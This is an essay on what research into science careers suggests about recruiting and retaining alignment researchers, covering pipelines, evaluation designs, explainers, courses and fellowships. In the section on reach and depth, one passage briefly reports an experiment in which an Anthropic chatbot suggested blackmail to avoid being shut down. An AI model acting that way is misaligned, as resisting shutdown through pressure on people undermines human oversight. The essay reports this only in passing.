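# What research on science careers shows about recruiting and retaining alignment researchers

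## Research careers, alignment research and how their study works

Research on science careers is the study of how people become professional scientists and why many of them leave. Economists, sociologists and education researchers have worked on it for decades, and they know a fair amount about biology and engineering students and about academics who publish. Alignment research is a much newer field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The people who run its courses, pay its newcomers and write its popular introductions want the field to grow. They need to know who becomes interested, who gets a first try at research, who finds a job afterwards and who is still there ten years later, which career researchers have already studied in other sciences.

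### The field and the way into it

Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, and most surveys and programmes count people across that wider field. Its boundaries are unclear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about their own work. A figure for people "in AI safety" can include policy analysts and computer-security specialists as well as alignment researchers.

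Field-building is work meant to increase the number and quality of people in a research field. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* has a looser definition, covering anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early and still pays for much of the work. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, lists everyday tasks such as organising fellowships, matching candidates with employers, giving career advice and telling donors where money would help. A sociological paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, adds that the community has developed and spread its ideas through web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

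Much of this system exists because alignment research developed largely outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say his essays and Harry Potter fan fiction drew them into the field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016, but until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern. AI companies and donor-funded non-profits now do a growing share of the research.

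A newcomer today usually starts with a public explainer, meaning a video, book, essay or website that introduces alignment to people outside the field. Next comes a course or a local group, then a short research project, then a fellowship (a paid, time-limited research programme, usually of three to six months, in which a newcomer works under a mentor), and finally a paid post. The programmes' own calls for applicants show this order. ML4Good (2026), a bootcamp of about a week, looks for people who have already taken a first step such as a course or a university group's events. ARENA (2025) advertises that its alumni have gone on to fellowships and to jobs at research organisations. The main programmes along the route are these:

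- BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses in cohorts. It began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, and BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives a total of more than 10,000 people trained.
- University groups introduce students to the subject on campus. Kairos, an organisation that supports them, put their number at nearly 100 in *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement, up from a few dozen.
- SPAR, which Kairos also runs, pairs newcomers with mentors for part-time, remote projects of three months, typically at 5 to 20 hours a week, and requires no research experience.
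- AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects chosen in advance.
- ARENA is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London that teaches the machine-learning engineering used in safety research.
- MATS (2026) is a funded ten-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, which more than 80% of fellows extend by 6 to 12 months.
- The Anthropic Fellows programme gives people four months of funded research under mentors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

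The doctorate is the older route and runs alongside this one. It is slow by the field's standards. In some sciences a publishable result can take a whole six-year doctorate, as Transformer notes, while AI experiments take far less time. Computer science departments have nonetheless become more receptive to safety research, and students want to do it. People also move between the two routes in both directions. The alumni of LASR Labs, a London fellowship, include doctoral students working on AI safety, and 12 of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026 held a doctorate or were working towards one.

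### Pipeline and pathways

Career researchers would call the sequence from explainer to paid post a pipeline, meaning a series of stages from first interest to an established research career. The conversion rate is the share of people at one stage who reach the next, and attrition is the loss of people who leave research for good. Anyone who thinks in these terms will try to reduce losses at the transition where the most people drop out, or else recruit more people into the first stage.

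Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying Attrition in Science*, review the debate over the pipeline model of science careers, most of which concerns women in science. The model assumes that people move through career stages more or less passively, and that at each stage they either advance to the next or leave altogether. Critics object that it doesn't explain who leaves or why, and that it focuses on the supposed shortcomings of individuals rather than on their workplaces. The model also includes little about demand. In the 1980s, the US National Science Foundation used pipeline models to forecast large shortages of scientists and engineers, which did not occur.

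A simpler objection is that the pipeline metaphor doesn't fit many scientists' careers. In *Problematizing the STEM pipeline metaphor*, Cannady, Greenwald and Harris (2014) reviewed earlier studies and analysed an American survey that had followed a cohort of pupils from 1988. They found that nearly half of those who became scientists or engineers had not followed the pipeline's trajectory. They propose speaking of pathways instead, and sort the actual routes into four typical trajectories.

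In the pathways view, people may enter late, skip a stage, or fit a career around having children, and their outcomes depend heavily on their department or firm. Remedies therefore focus on changing the workplace rather than the person. This view is probably closer to the truth, but it is harder to use because it gives funders no single rate for comparing two programmes and requires workplace data that researchers seldom have. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that they lacked such data. They used publication records, so they could follow individuals for two decades but could not study the departments where those people worked.

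Alignment shows why both pictures are needed. Suppose 1,000 people finish a course one year and 100 people start fellowships the next. If 60 of those fellows never took the course, its conversion rate is 4%, and dividing the totals to get 10% gives the course too much credit. People do take these steps out of order. When ARENA (2026) surveyed the 26 participants in its summer round, eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships, or had recently been, although a bootcamp is supposed to come first.

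### Four kinds of evidence

Funders want to know a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to the participants and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have four main ways of estimating it, which differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest way to evaluate a programme is to ask its participants. ARENA's 26 participants rated their skill at evaluating language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They guessed that learning the full material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks, against five on the course. Such answers can explain how a programme works. One participant, for example, wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than the speed. But they don't measure progress precisely, because participants can change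 how they use the scale. At the end of the course, a significant minority said they had underrated themselves at the start. Self-ratings are also known to be biased upward. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017), a review of American evidence, describes a check that compared ratings on one standard survey with students' answers in their own words. The ratings exaggerated how much more likely the students had become to go to graduate school.

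Job placements are more objective than ratings, but on their own they prove little more about a programme's effect. Six of ARENA's participants had confirmed full-time posts in the field when the course ended, although ARENA reports that all six had their offers before it began. MATS states that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and LASR Labs gives 90% for its past cohorts. Neither figure shows how many of them would have entered the field without the programme.

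Such figures can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 people apply to a programme that has no effect on whether they stay in research, and 40 of them would stay either way. The reviewers are good at spotting commitment, so the 50 people they admit include 35 of those 40. A few years later, 35 of the 50 admitted applicants (70%) are still in research, compared with 5 of the 50 rejected ones (10%). A director who attributed the gap of 60 percentage points to the programme would conclude that it had kept 30 people in research, when it had kept none. This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that arises because a programme admits people who would have done better anyway. If the reviewers had chosen at random, each group would have included about 20 of the 40, and about 40% of each group would have stayed in research.

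Now suppose the programme keeps 5 of the 15 admitted people who would otherwise have left. The share of the admitted group who stay rises to 80%, and the programme caused 10 points of that. An outsider who sees only the 80% cannot tell whether the programme caused ten points of it, none or forty. Zurek doubts that 80% holds for fellowships in general, and adds that a fellowship that admits less committed people will probably see fewer of them stay but has more room to change what they do. A high rate of staying may partly reflect a cautious choice of fellows.

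A matched comparison tries to remove the selection effect by comparing participants with non-participants who resemble them on recorded traits. The National Academies describe a good example from the University of Texas at Austin, where first-year students could choose a sequence of up to three research courses. Rodenbusch and colleagues (2016) built a comparison group using 13 recorded variables, including test scores, family income, parents' education and school science credits. Students who took all three courses were more likely to graduate with a degree in science or engineering. However, students chose the courses themselves, and none of the variables measured how much they wanted to be scientists. The National Academies raise the same doubt about most of the studies they reviewed. In the example of the 100 applicants, matching on degrees and grades would leave much of the false gap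 if the reviewers had picked people for their determination.

Comparisons around an admission cutoff avoid this problem by using reviewers' scores. Suppose a programme scores every applicant from 0 to 100 and admits those with 70 or more. An applicant with 71 and one with 69 differ by little more than chance in the scoring. If people just above the cutoff stay in research much more often than people just below it, admission is very likely the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires that the programme kept its scores, that staff made no exceptions for applicants they favoured, and that many applicants scored near the cutoff, which may not be the case for a course with 27 places. The result also applies only to borderline candidates and may be wrong for the strongest ones. In alignment, Zurek notes that rejected candidates sometimes get a recommendation to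 another programme. The comparison then measures how much more one fellowship helps than its rivals do, which is less than how much a fellowship helps compared with having none.

The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which are rare. A lottery decides who gets in, so determined people end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The National Academies cite Nagda and colleagues (1998) as one of the few teams to select applicants for a research programme at random. Participants left their field of study less often than the controls, with the clearest effect among African American students. White participants dropped out at half the rate of their controls, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could have produced it. A lottery removes the selection effect, but a small trial can still miss a real difference. A fellowship with many more good applicants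 than places could still run a trial cheaply by drawing lots among the candidates its reviewers cannot tell apart.

### Why results from other sciences may not carry over

Even a flawless trial on biology students would leave open whether its result holds for alignment, partly because alignment is a small field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Zurek, who had been around the field for only four months but consulted many people in it, found no careful estimate of its size more recent than 2023. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. The effect of a programme therefore depends heavily on the field's absorption capacity, the number of newcomers it can employ and supervise in a year. The graduates of one summer programme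 hardly affect anyone else's chances in a large science, but in alignment they may be competing with others for the same few posts. A trial that compared admitted with rejected applicants could then show a benefit to participants even if the programme added nobody to the field.

Many entrants also come from other careers. Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024 to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research. ARENA's earlier rounds leaned towards mid-career software engineers, while its summer 2026 round drew more on academics, including people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. The undergraduate studies mostly measure whether a student of about twenty keeps the same major and graduates. An engineer of thirty-five who gives up a salary to retrain has already shown more resolve than such a student and has more to lose.

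Transformer quotes a group of researchers who criticize some of the field's work but grant that most AI safety researchers act out of genuine concern about what powerful AI will do to society. This is an impression, not a survey result, but few people who know the field would dispute it. That motivation makes the older evidence more relevant to alignment, since the National Academies' studies of students from under-represented groups dealt almost entirely with highly motivated people, and show more about how to sustain motivation than how to create it. But concern about AI can also lead to career choices that make the comparison harder. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years has little reason to begin a six-year doctorate. Someone who came because of the risk may leave research for a government post and consider it the better contribution, though most studies of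 scientists would record the move as a loss.

The usual measure of leaving science also suits alignment research poorly. Kwiek and Szymula count scientists as having left once they stop publishing in academic journals, which about a third of those who started in 2000 did within five years. By that measure, many working alignment researchers would count as having left, because AI companies restrict what their staff may publish and much of the remaining research appears on web forums such as LessWrong.

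## Public explainers and the start of interest

Many scientists say they became interested in their field as children. Robert Tai, an education researcher at the University of Virginia, and three colleagues measured how well an early interest predicts a later degree (University of Virginia, 2006). They used a national survey that had asked American eighth-graders in 1988, at about 13, what work they expected to be doing at 30. The team analysed the 3,359 who held a college degree by 2000, allowing for test scores, demographics and parents' education and occupations. Those who had named a job in science were twice as likely as the rest to have studied life sciences, and three times as likely to have studied physical sciences or engineering. Pupils with average maths scores who expected a science career were much more likely to take a degree in physical science or engineering than high scorers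 who did not expect one.

An expectation at 13 may still reflect something the survey didn't measure, such as a relative who worked in science, and Tai's team wrote that they had not proved an unbroken causal chain. Tai and Adam Maltese later analysed the same survey again and found that pupils who had wanted such a career in eighth grade made up only 20% of those who eventually earned degrees in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), so recruiting only from that group would have missed most graduates (University of Virginia, 2011). Interest and confidence during high school were also associated with finishing a STEM degree, but the level of the courses a student had attempted was not.

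Scientists often remember their interest starting even earlier. For *Eyeballs in the Fridge* (2009), Maltese and Tai analysed 116 interviews with chemists, physicists and graduate students, of whom 65% said their interest began before middle school. Women were more likely than men to credit something at school. According to Education Week's *Education Report Roundup* (2010), most men recalled things they had started by themselves, such as home experiments or reading science fiction. King's College London's brief on the same research, *First sources of scientists' and graduate students' interest in science* (2011), gives the number of interviewees as 85. It attributes their first interest to their own curiosity in 45% of cases, to school or enrichment activities in 40% and to family in 15%. The interviews included only people who stayed in science, not those who had an early interest but chose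 other careers.

Patent records don't depend on memory. In *Who becomes an inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked them to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income, and test scores in early childhood explained little of the gap. They concluded that growing up around innovation had a causal effect, which depended on the child's gender and the type of technology. Such a specific effect suggests role models or family contacts rather than better schools, which would presumably raise a child's chances in many fields at once. They infer that many "lost Einsteins" never met anyone who invented things. However, these children were exposed to innovation over years, so the findings may not apply to an explainer that might take ten minutes.

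In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?*, Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) tested one-hour classroom visits by women scientists in a trial with 19,451 students at 98 high schools around Paris. They chose half of the classes at random for a visit, and the 56 scientists described their careers and showed two short videos. Among girls in the final year of the science track, enrolment in selective STEM programmes rose by 3.1 percentage points from 11%, and enrolment in male-dominated programmes, such as mathematics, physics and engineering, rose by 3.4 points from 17%. The visits therefore changed the choices of about one in thirty of these girls, usually those who were already good at maths. In grade 10, where students choose a track for the rest of high school, the visits had no detectable effect.

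The visits did this even though students who received one reported liking science subjects no more than other students did, and their marks were no better. But they thought better of science jobs, for instance that these paid well and left room for a family. A programme can therefore change students' choices without raising their interest in the subject. The girls who responded to the visits were already studying science and had applications to fill in that spring.

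### Books, films and videos

Few studies test whether a popular book, film or video changes what people study or do for a living. Most research on the question instead asks people afterwards whether they were influenced. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the interaction between science fiction enthusiasm and career aspirations*, surveyed 239 astronomers at a British conference. Of these, 93% were interested in science fiction and 69% said it had influenced their life or career choices. *On the links between Astronomy, Astronomers, and Science Fiction* (2024) explains that delegates answered by placing a sticker on a poster, with one axis for how much they liked or disliked the genre and the other for how much it had influenced them. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to stop at the poster. A more serious problem is that Stanway had no comparison group of people who read the same novels but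 chose other careers. Terry and Peck (2019), in *Television as a Career Motivator and Education Tool*, asked 291 Australian nursing students about medical dramas and also lacked a comparison group.

*Role models in movies* (Riley, 2021) is the best experiment with a film. It randomly assigned each of 1,500 secondary students in Kampala to see one of two films at the cinema shortly before their national exams. One was *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion. The other was a fantasy film, which served as a placebo because a trip to the cinema was itself a rare treat. Among the younger students, 85% of those who saw *Queen of Katwe* passed maths a week later, compared with 73% of those who saw the fantasy film. Older students who saw *Queen of Katwe* were 6 percentage points more likely to apply to a public university. For the young women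 among them, the increase was 15 points, which closed the gap with the men. The outing cost about $5 per student.

Riley had only administrative records, so she could not tell whether the film had raised ambitions, weakened a stereotype or simply made people study harder. The film also did not advertise a profession. Her trial shows that a two-hour film can change an educational decision when the decision is close and the heroine resembles the viewer. Comparable trials of popular-science books or YouTube channels are hard to find.

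### What people in the field name as influences

The evidence from alignment looks more like Stanway's than like Riley's. Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until recently as Open Philanthropy, pays for many of the field's courses, groups and fellowships. In 2023 its staff asked people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. The respondents answered without a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the foundation's staff, gives the results for 329 people:

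| Influence | What it is | Share naming it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Student societies | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice: website, podcast and calls | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx | Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Essays and fiction | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill | Philosopher, *Doing Good Better* | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer | Philosopher of charity and animal ethics | 4% | 14 |
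| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, *Superintelligence* | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord | Philosopher, *The Precipice* | 4% | 12 |
| Scott Alexander | Blogger | 3% | 9 |

Respondents mentioned the six authors 101 times in total, so at most 31% of respondents named any of the six, and fewer did if some people named more than one. No YouTube channel is among the commonly named influences, each of which had at least five mentions.

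The essay acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. The staff found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations that run courses and groups. The foundation was asking about its own grantees, and respondents who knew this may have thought of those grantees first; 60% named at least one programme that the team was funding. The answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022, when many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. The essay's author thinks newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly. Because the answers mostly predate the public's discovery of chatbots, they are a poor guide to what an 18-year-old watches today.

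The survey's largest gap is that it left out people who read the same books or joined the same groups and then did something else. Suppose 100,000 students had read Bostrom and 5,000 had joined a university group. Since 82 respondents credited the groups and 12 credited Bostrom, a group member would have been about 137 times as likely as a reader to end up in the survey and give credit. If only 3,000 had read Bostrom, the ratio would fall to about four. Nobody has the real numbers. A group also costs far more per person than a book, so even the right ratio would not be enough to decide where a donor's next dollar should go.

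Credit is also hard to divide because people may overlook an early influence that led to the later ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the research organisation Apollo, told the essay's author that someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. When he listed what had mattered most, he named people he looked up to, personal grants and the MATS fellowship, but not the book. It may have had little effect, or it may have been the reason he noticed those people, in which case nothing later would have happened without it. A list of top influences cannot distinguish these cases, and it favours the most recent and longest-lasting influences.

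Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey asked about first contact as well as later influence. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes an invitation-only survey of 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, and calls the results mainly data about success stories. For about 36% of respondents, another person played some part in their first contact with effective altruism or neighbouring ideas, which include AI risk. The other 64% found the ideas by themselves, for example by searching for careers advice online. The median age at first contact was 20.

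Later influences came more from organisations and other people. Among the specific people, organisations, works and groups that respondents placed in their top four, Rose gives organisations about 40% of the credit, individual people 30%, written or recorded content 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. These shares cover a minority of the 867 answers, because about 62%, according to Open Philanthropy, fitted none of the categories, with entries such as "my mom". Content therefore accounted for roughly 6% of everything respondents listed. Organisations' share was about 10 percentage points higher when respondents picked three influences from a fixed list of 34 than when they answered the open question.

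So people often encounter the ideas alone, in print or on a screen, and decide what to do about them with other people. The individual stories in the essay fit this pattern, although its author acknowledges selecting them. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction at 14 and discovered the surrounding community through it. At Cambridge he still expected to go into finance. He credits his change of plan to friends in a student group, a call with 80,000 Hours that put him in touch with people doing the work, and a year of internships. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* as a new student at Harvard and then joined the seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about such risks. He thought it mattered a great deal that they believed in him and pressed him to apply for things.

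Larger surveys of effective altruists, most of whom do not do alignment research, suggest that a popular broadcaster can change who arrives within a year, though a survey of established people will not show the change for several years. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 15.2% of people who got involved that year had first heard of the movement on a podcast, and 59% of those traced it to one host, Sam Harris. In Open Philanthropy's survey, the share was about 2%. Its respondents had typically first met the ideas in 2015, before most of the podcasts, and the foundation's advisers had taken two to four years to notice them. Podcast listeners may also drop out more often, but we cannot tell by comparing two surveys from the same year.

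The *EA Survey 2022* also found a gender difference. Among respondents who did not describe themselves as men, 30.2% had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 18.4% of men. Maltese and Tai found a similar split in their interviews with physicists and chemists, in which men had more often become interested on their own. Explainers that people must find on their own may therefore bring in more men than women.

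### What a minute of attention is worth

Donors who pay for explainers need some way to compare them, and in 2025 Manifund, a site for funding such projects, published a first attempt. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, value a video by this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message alignment

They divide the result by what the videos cost, including the makers' unpaid time valued at a market wage. The first three terms give the minutes people watched. Where creators did not supply their own data, they assume the average viewer watches 33% of a video.

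The other three terms are matters of judgement. The audience weight is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence, more ability or a career still to choose. Austin and Abramovitch expect most values to lie between 1 and 10. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained alignment on YouTube for about ten years. If a donor would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5. Message alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the donor wants people to hear. A donor who mainly wants viewers to change careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause.

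Miles's own channel makes a good worked example because his fidelity score is 1 by definition. Austin and Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. They knew of about $300,000 in grants over three years, stretched that rate over ten, and got a cost of about $1 million. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting for the audience. With message alignment also at 1, the result depends on the audience weight as follows:

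| Audience weight | Where the weight comes from | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random person | 32 |
| 4 | The model's weight for Rational Animations, an animated channel | 126 |
| 12 | The model's weight for Miles | 379 |

Austin and Abramovitch estimate that a dollar buys about 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising, and about 10 minutes through paying people the world's average wage to watch. Miles's channel does better than both in every row of the table, even if his viewers are assumed to be average. The comparison between channels is much less certain. A donor who thinks Miles's audience resembles that of Rational Animations would cut his result by two-thirds.

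Austin and Abramovitch chose 12 because nearly everyone they asked to name an AI safety YouTuber thought of Miles first, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. These answers are reasonable evidence that the channel has had an effect, but using them to choose the number means the model's most influential input already includes a guess at the result the model is supposed to estimate. Another creator in the ranking objected in a comment that Miles comes to mind because he was the earliest and shows his face on camera.

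The same creator found errors in the data. Austin and Abramovitch had the viewing time for his short clips wrong by a factor of ten and, he argued, the cost wrong by a factor of three, at $24,000 instead of $8,000. His figures raised the clips from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389, about level with Miles. The viewing time is a matter of fact, but the cost depends partly on whether to count weeks he worked before his grant, which his figure leaves out. He also pointed out that the model had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views of the institute's channel, when the podcast had only about 1 million. His own most-watched podcasts held viewers for about 12% of their length, far below the assumed 33%. The published ranking is not much use for choosing between channels, since one creator's corrections changed his score twentyfold.

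In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, the creator develops a deeper objection, that minutes are the wrong thing to count. He quotes Michael Dickens, another commenter, who suspected that the hundredth minute a viewer watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch had replied that people seldom act on a one-minute clip but do act on long podcasts and books. Both could be right if it takes some minimum of attention to influence anyone and further hours add little. Abramovitch also conceded that his real goal is action, which can be counted separately.

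*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* compares how often videos led viewers to take one kind of action, emailing their political representatives. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to do this. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with the same campaign group, ControlAI, which had 1.4 million views and produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking, because Siliconversations asked for one thing throughout and its viewers may also have been more committed to begin with. Sending an email that takes 17 seconds also doesn't predict a change of career.

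Donors funding recruitment want to know the cost of each additional researcher. If Miles's channel brought 20 people into the field who would not otherwise have come, each cost about $50,000. The cost would be about $330,000 each for three people and $10,000 each for 100. Austin and Abramovitch heard from "a few" such people but did not look for them systematically. Any estimate should also give some of the credit to whichever course or mentor came next.

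### Reach and depth

Since 2025, campaigners have paid for audiences on a larger scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in 2026, reports that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. At that rate, it would spend more in one year than Austin and Abramovitch think Miles's channel cost in ten. The eight-week Frame Fellowship in Berkeley has supported about a dozen experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they make during the fellowship is about AI's effects on society.

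Much of this money has a political aim. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, speaks of an "awareness gap with the public", so it would be unfair to judge his videos by the number of researchers they produce. Their view counts are also poor evidence about recruitment. Hank Green, the SciShow host who made a sponsored episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it silly to suppose AI would kill everyone. Viewers who trust him may come away curious but unpersuaded. Perhaps one of them could later become a researcher, but nobody has tracked them to find out.

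Public explainers may matter most when they reach people the field would otherwise miss. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa and the African diaspora. If Bell and colleagues are right that people need to see someone like themselves doing the work, a creator such as Oganah could reach people whom a lecture in San Francisco would not. But Bell and colleagues studied long exposure to inventors, and a video about AI and jobs may not show any researchers.

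Chasing views can also distort what viewers learn about the research. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it went on to get 10 million views. Such a title may suit a creator who wants to alarm voters, but it is less suitable for one who hopes some viewers will apply for jobs analysing such experiments, because most of them are considerably less dramatic.

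A video with a large audience could be worthwhile for recruitment even if very few viewers become researchers. If one viewer in 100,000 became an alignment researcher because of SciShow's episode, its 1.8 million views would yield 18 people, a useful addition to a field with a few thousand members at most. Researchers could not detect a rate that low by surveying viewers, so they would have to ask people who apply to courses and fellowships what they had watched and read, and when.

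### What carries a reader onward

People who make explainers control three things that might help an interested reader get further: the next step the explainer offers, how it portrays the work, and whether anyone can contact the reader again. Trials from other fields are relevant to the first two, but no one has properly tested any of the three in alignment.

The timing of a next step appears to matter a lot. At West Point, the US military academy, students are randomly assigned to take certain courses either during the semester in which they must choose a major or after it. Patterson, Pope and Feudo used this as a natural experiment and found that students who took a subject in the semester of the choice were more than twice as likely to major in it. About half of the effect lasted until graduation, although switching was easy. Similarly, the visits in the French trial worked on girls who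 were about to apply to university. Makers of explainers can't choose when someone finds a video, but they can promote it when students are picking courses or doctoral topics. They can also link to a programme that is taking applications instead of a general reading list, which doesn't require a decision. It is unknown whether a better link would produce more alignment researchers. The email campaign suggests that people respond to a single clear request, but that request was much smaller.

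There is better support for giving students a realistic picture of the work. The women who visited the French classes were either young academic researchers or scientists at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, whose foundation ran the programme. Breda and colleagues found that L'Oréal's scientists had the larger effect on girls' enrolment in selective programmes. They did more to improve the girls' view of science jobs and left less of an impression that women are scarce in science. Visits that dwelt on that scarcity made some students more inclined to believe that women dislike science, while the most effective visitors talked about the job and made it attractive.

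People also have wrong ideas about which careers a subject leads to. Conlon and Patel (2023), in *What Jobs Come to Mind?*, found that American first-year students greatly overestimate how often a major leads to its best-known job, such as journalism for journalism students. Correcting this changed which majors the students meant to take and, less clearly, which courses they enrolled in. But in another large experiment, American undergraduates who learned about graduates' pay and job satisfaction changed their majors no more often than those who did not. A correction probably works only if it concerns something the person both gets wrong and cares about.

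People are probably mistaken about what alignment researchers do all day and how easy it is to become one. Nanda had known the arguments for years, but he says that working at DeepMind gave him a sense that "this is a career path". An explainer could give viewers some of that sense in a few minutes by following one researcher through a failed experiment and describing the skills it took, the pay, and how few junior posts there are. These details would put some viewers off. If those viewers would have left after a year of retraining anyway, this would help both them and the programmes, but nobody has measured how many good candidates would also be lost.

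The third tool, a way to stay in touch, has not been tested for its effect on careers, but it would make the other tools testable. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* suggests an easy first step, which is that 80,000 Hours could say whether its traffic rose after Miles published a career advice video that linked to its advising service. A mailing list allows a stronger test. Suppose a creator has 10,000 subscribers and randomly picks 5,000 to receive an invitation to a named course with a closing date, while the rest get the usual newsletter. If 50 people in the first group apply and 25 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Too few people on one list would go on to do research for the groups to be compared on that outcome, so several creators would have to pool their results. They would also have to wait, since Open Philanthropy's respondents took two to four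 years to be noticed even by people looking for them.

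## Courses and local groups

After reading about alignment, people usually join a course or a local group. Both give them regular meetings, peers who are reading the same things, and some idea of what to apply for next. When BlueDot Impact's founders announced the organisation, they argued that people are more likely to enter a field if they study it together over a sustained period and look into careers as they go. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guesses that courses and events lead people who had been following the subject online in a rather detached way to seriously consider changing careers.

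Education researchers have studied the same step among science students. Many attribute it to growing confidence, but the results of one large trial fit that explanation poorly.

### Confidence and identity

In this account, doing research makes students more confident that they can do it. Confident students come to think of themselves as scientists, and those who do are more likely to stay. Psychologists call this kind of confidence self-efficacy. It is narrower than self-esteem because it concerns a person's ability to do a specific task or work in a specific domain.

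Much of the support comes from surveys. *A Comparison of Internal Dispositions and Career Trajectories*, a paper about a summer neuroscience programme, describes a survey by Chemers and colleagues (2011) of hundreds of undergraduates, mostly from underrepresented ethnic groups. Students who had done research were more likely to intend to stay in science, and their greater confidence in doing research statistically accounted for at least part of that link. A sense of being a scientist accounted in the same way for at least part of the link between confidence and the intention to stay.

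All of this evidence comes from students' reports about themselves, and the links between their answers are correlations. A student who decided at 15 to become a biologist will probably look for a place in a laboratory, feel at home there and plan to stay. Her answers would fit the account even if working in the laboratory had no effect on her. The outcome was also students' intention to pursue a science career, which they may not carry out. Other researchers have found that self-rated confidence predicts later career choices, perhaps even after accounting for grades and test scores, but early determination could explain that too. Studies also differ on the order in which the steps occur.

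Over four summers, staff of the neuroscience programme randomly assigned 155 students either to an apprenticeship in one of more than 30 laboratories or to a team that studied crayfish in a single teaching laboratory. Students reported similar benefits from the two formats, and similar numbers were still on a scientific path four to seven years later. Because every student did research, the comparison can't show whether research or confidence keeps people in science. It is more useful to anyone short of mentors, since a few instructors in one room seem to have done about as well as dozens of separate supervisors, although a study of 155 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

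### A randomised trial of summer programmes

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of whether such programmes lead school students to science degrees. The programmes ran at an unnamed elite technical university in the north-eastern United States in the summers of 2014 to 2016. The students were about to start their last year of high school and had not yet applied to college. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample as 2,084. Nearly all the students came from groups underrepresented in science. They already had almost perfect grades, and their maths scores were two standard deviations above the national average.

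The university offered three programmes:

- In the six-week programme, about 80 students a year lived on campus and took a shortened version of the university's first-year curriculum. They also got college counselling and met scientists and engineers.
- The one-week programme packed an engineering project, laboratory tours and sessions on admissions into a single stay.
- The online programme lasted six months, with videos, assignments and discussion groups led by the university's own students, and included five days on campus.

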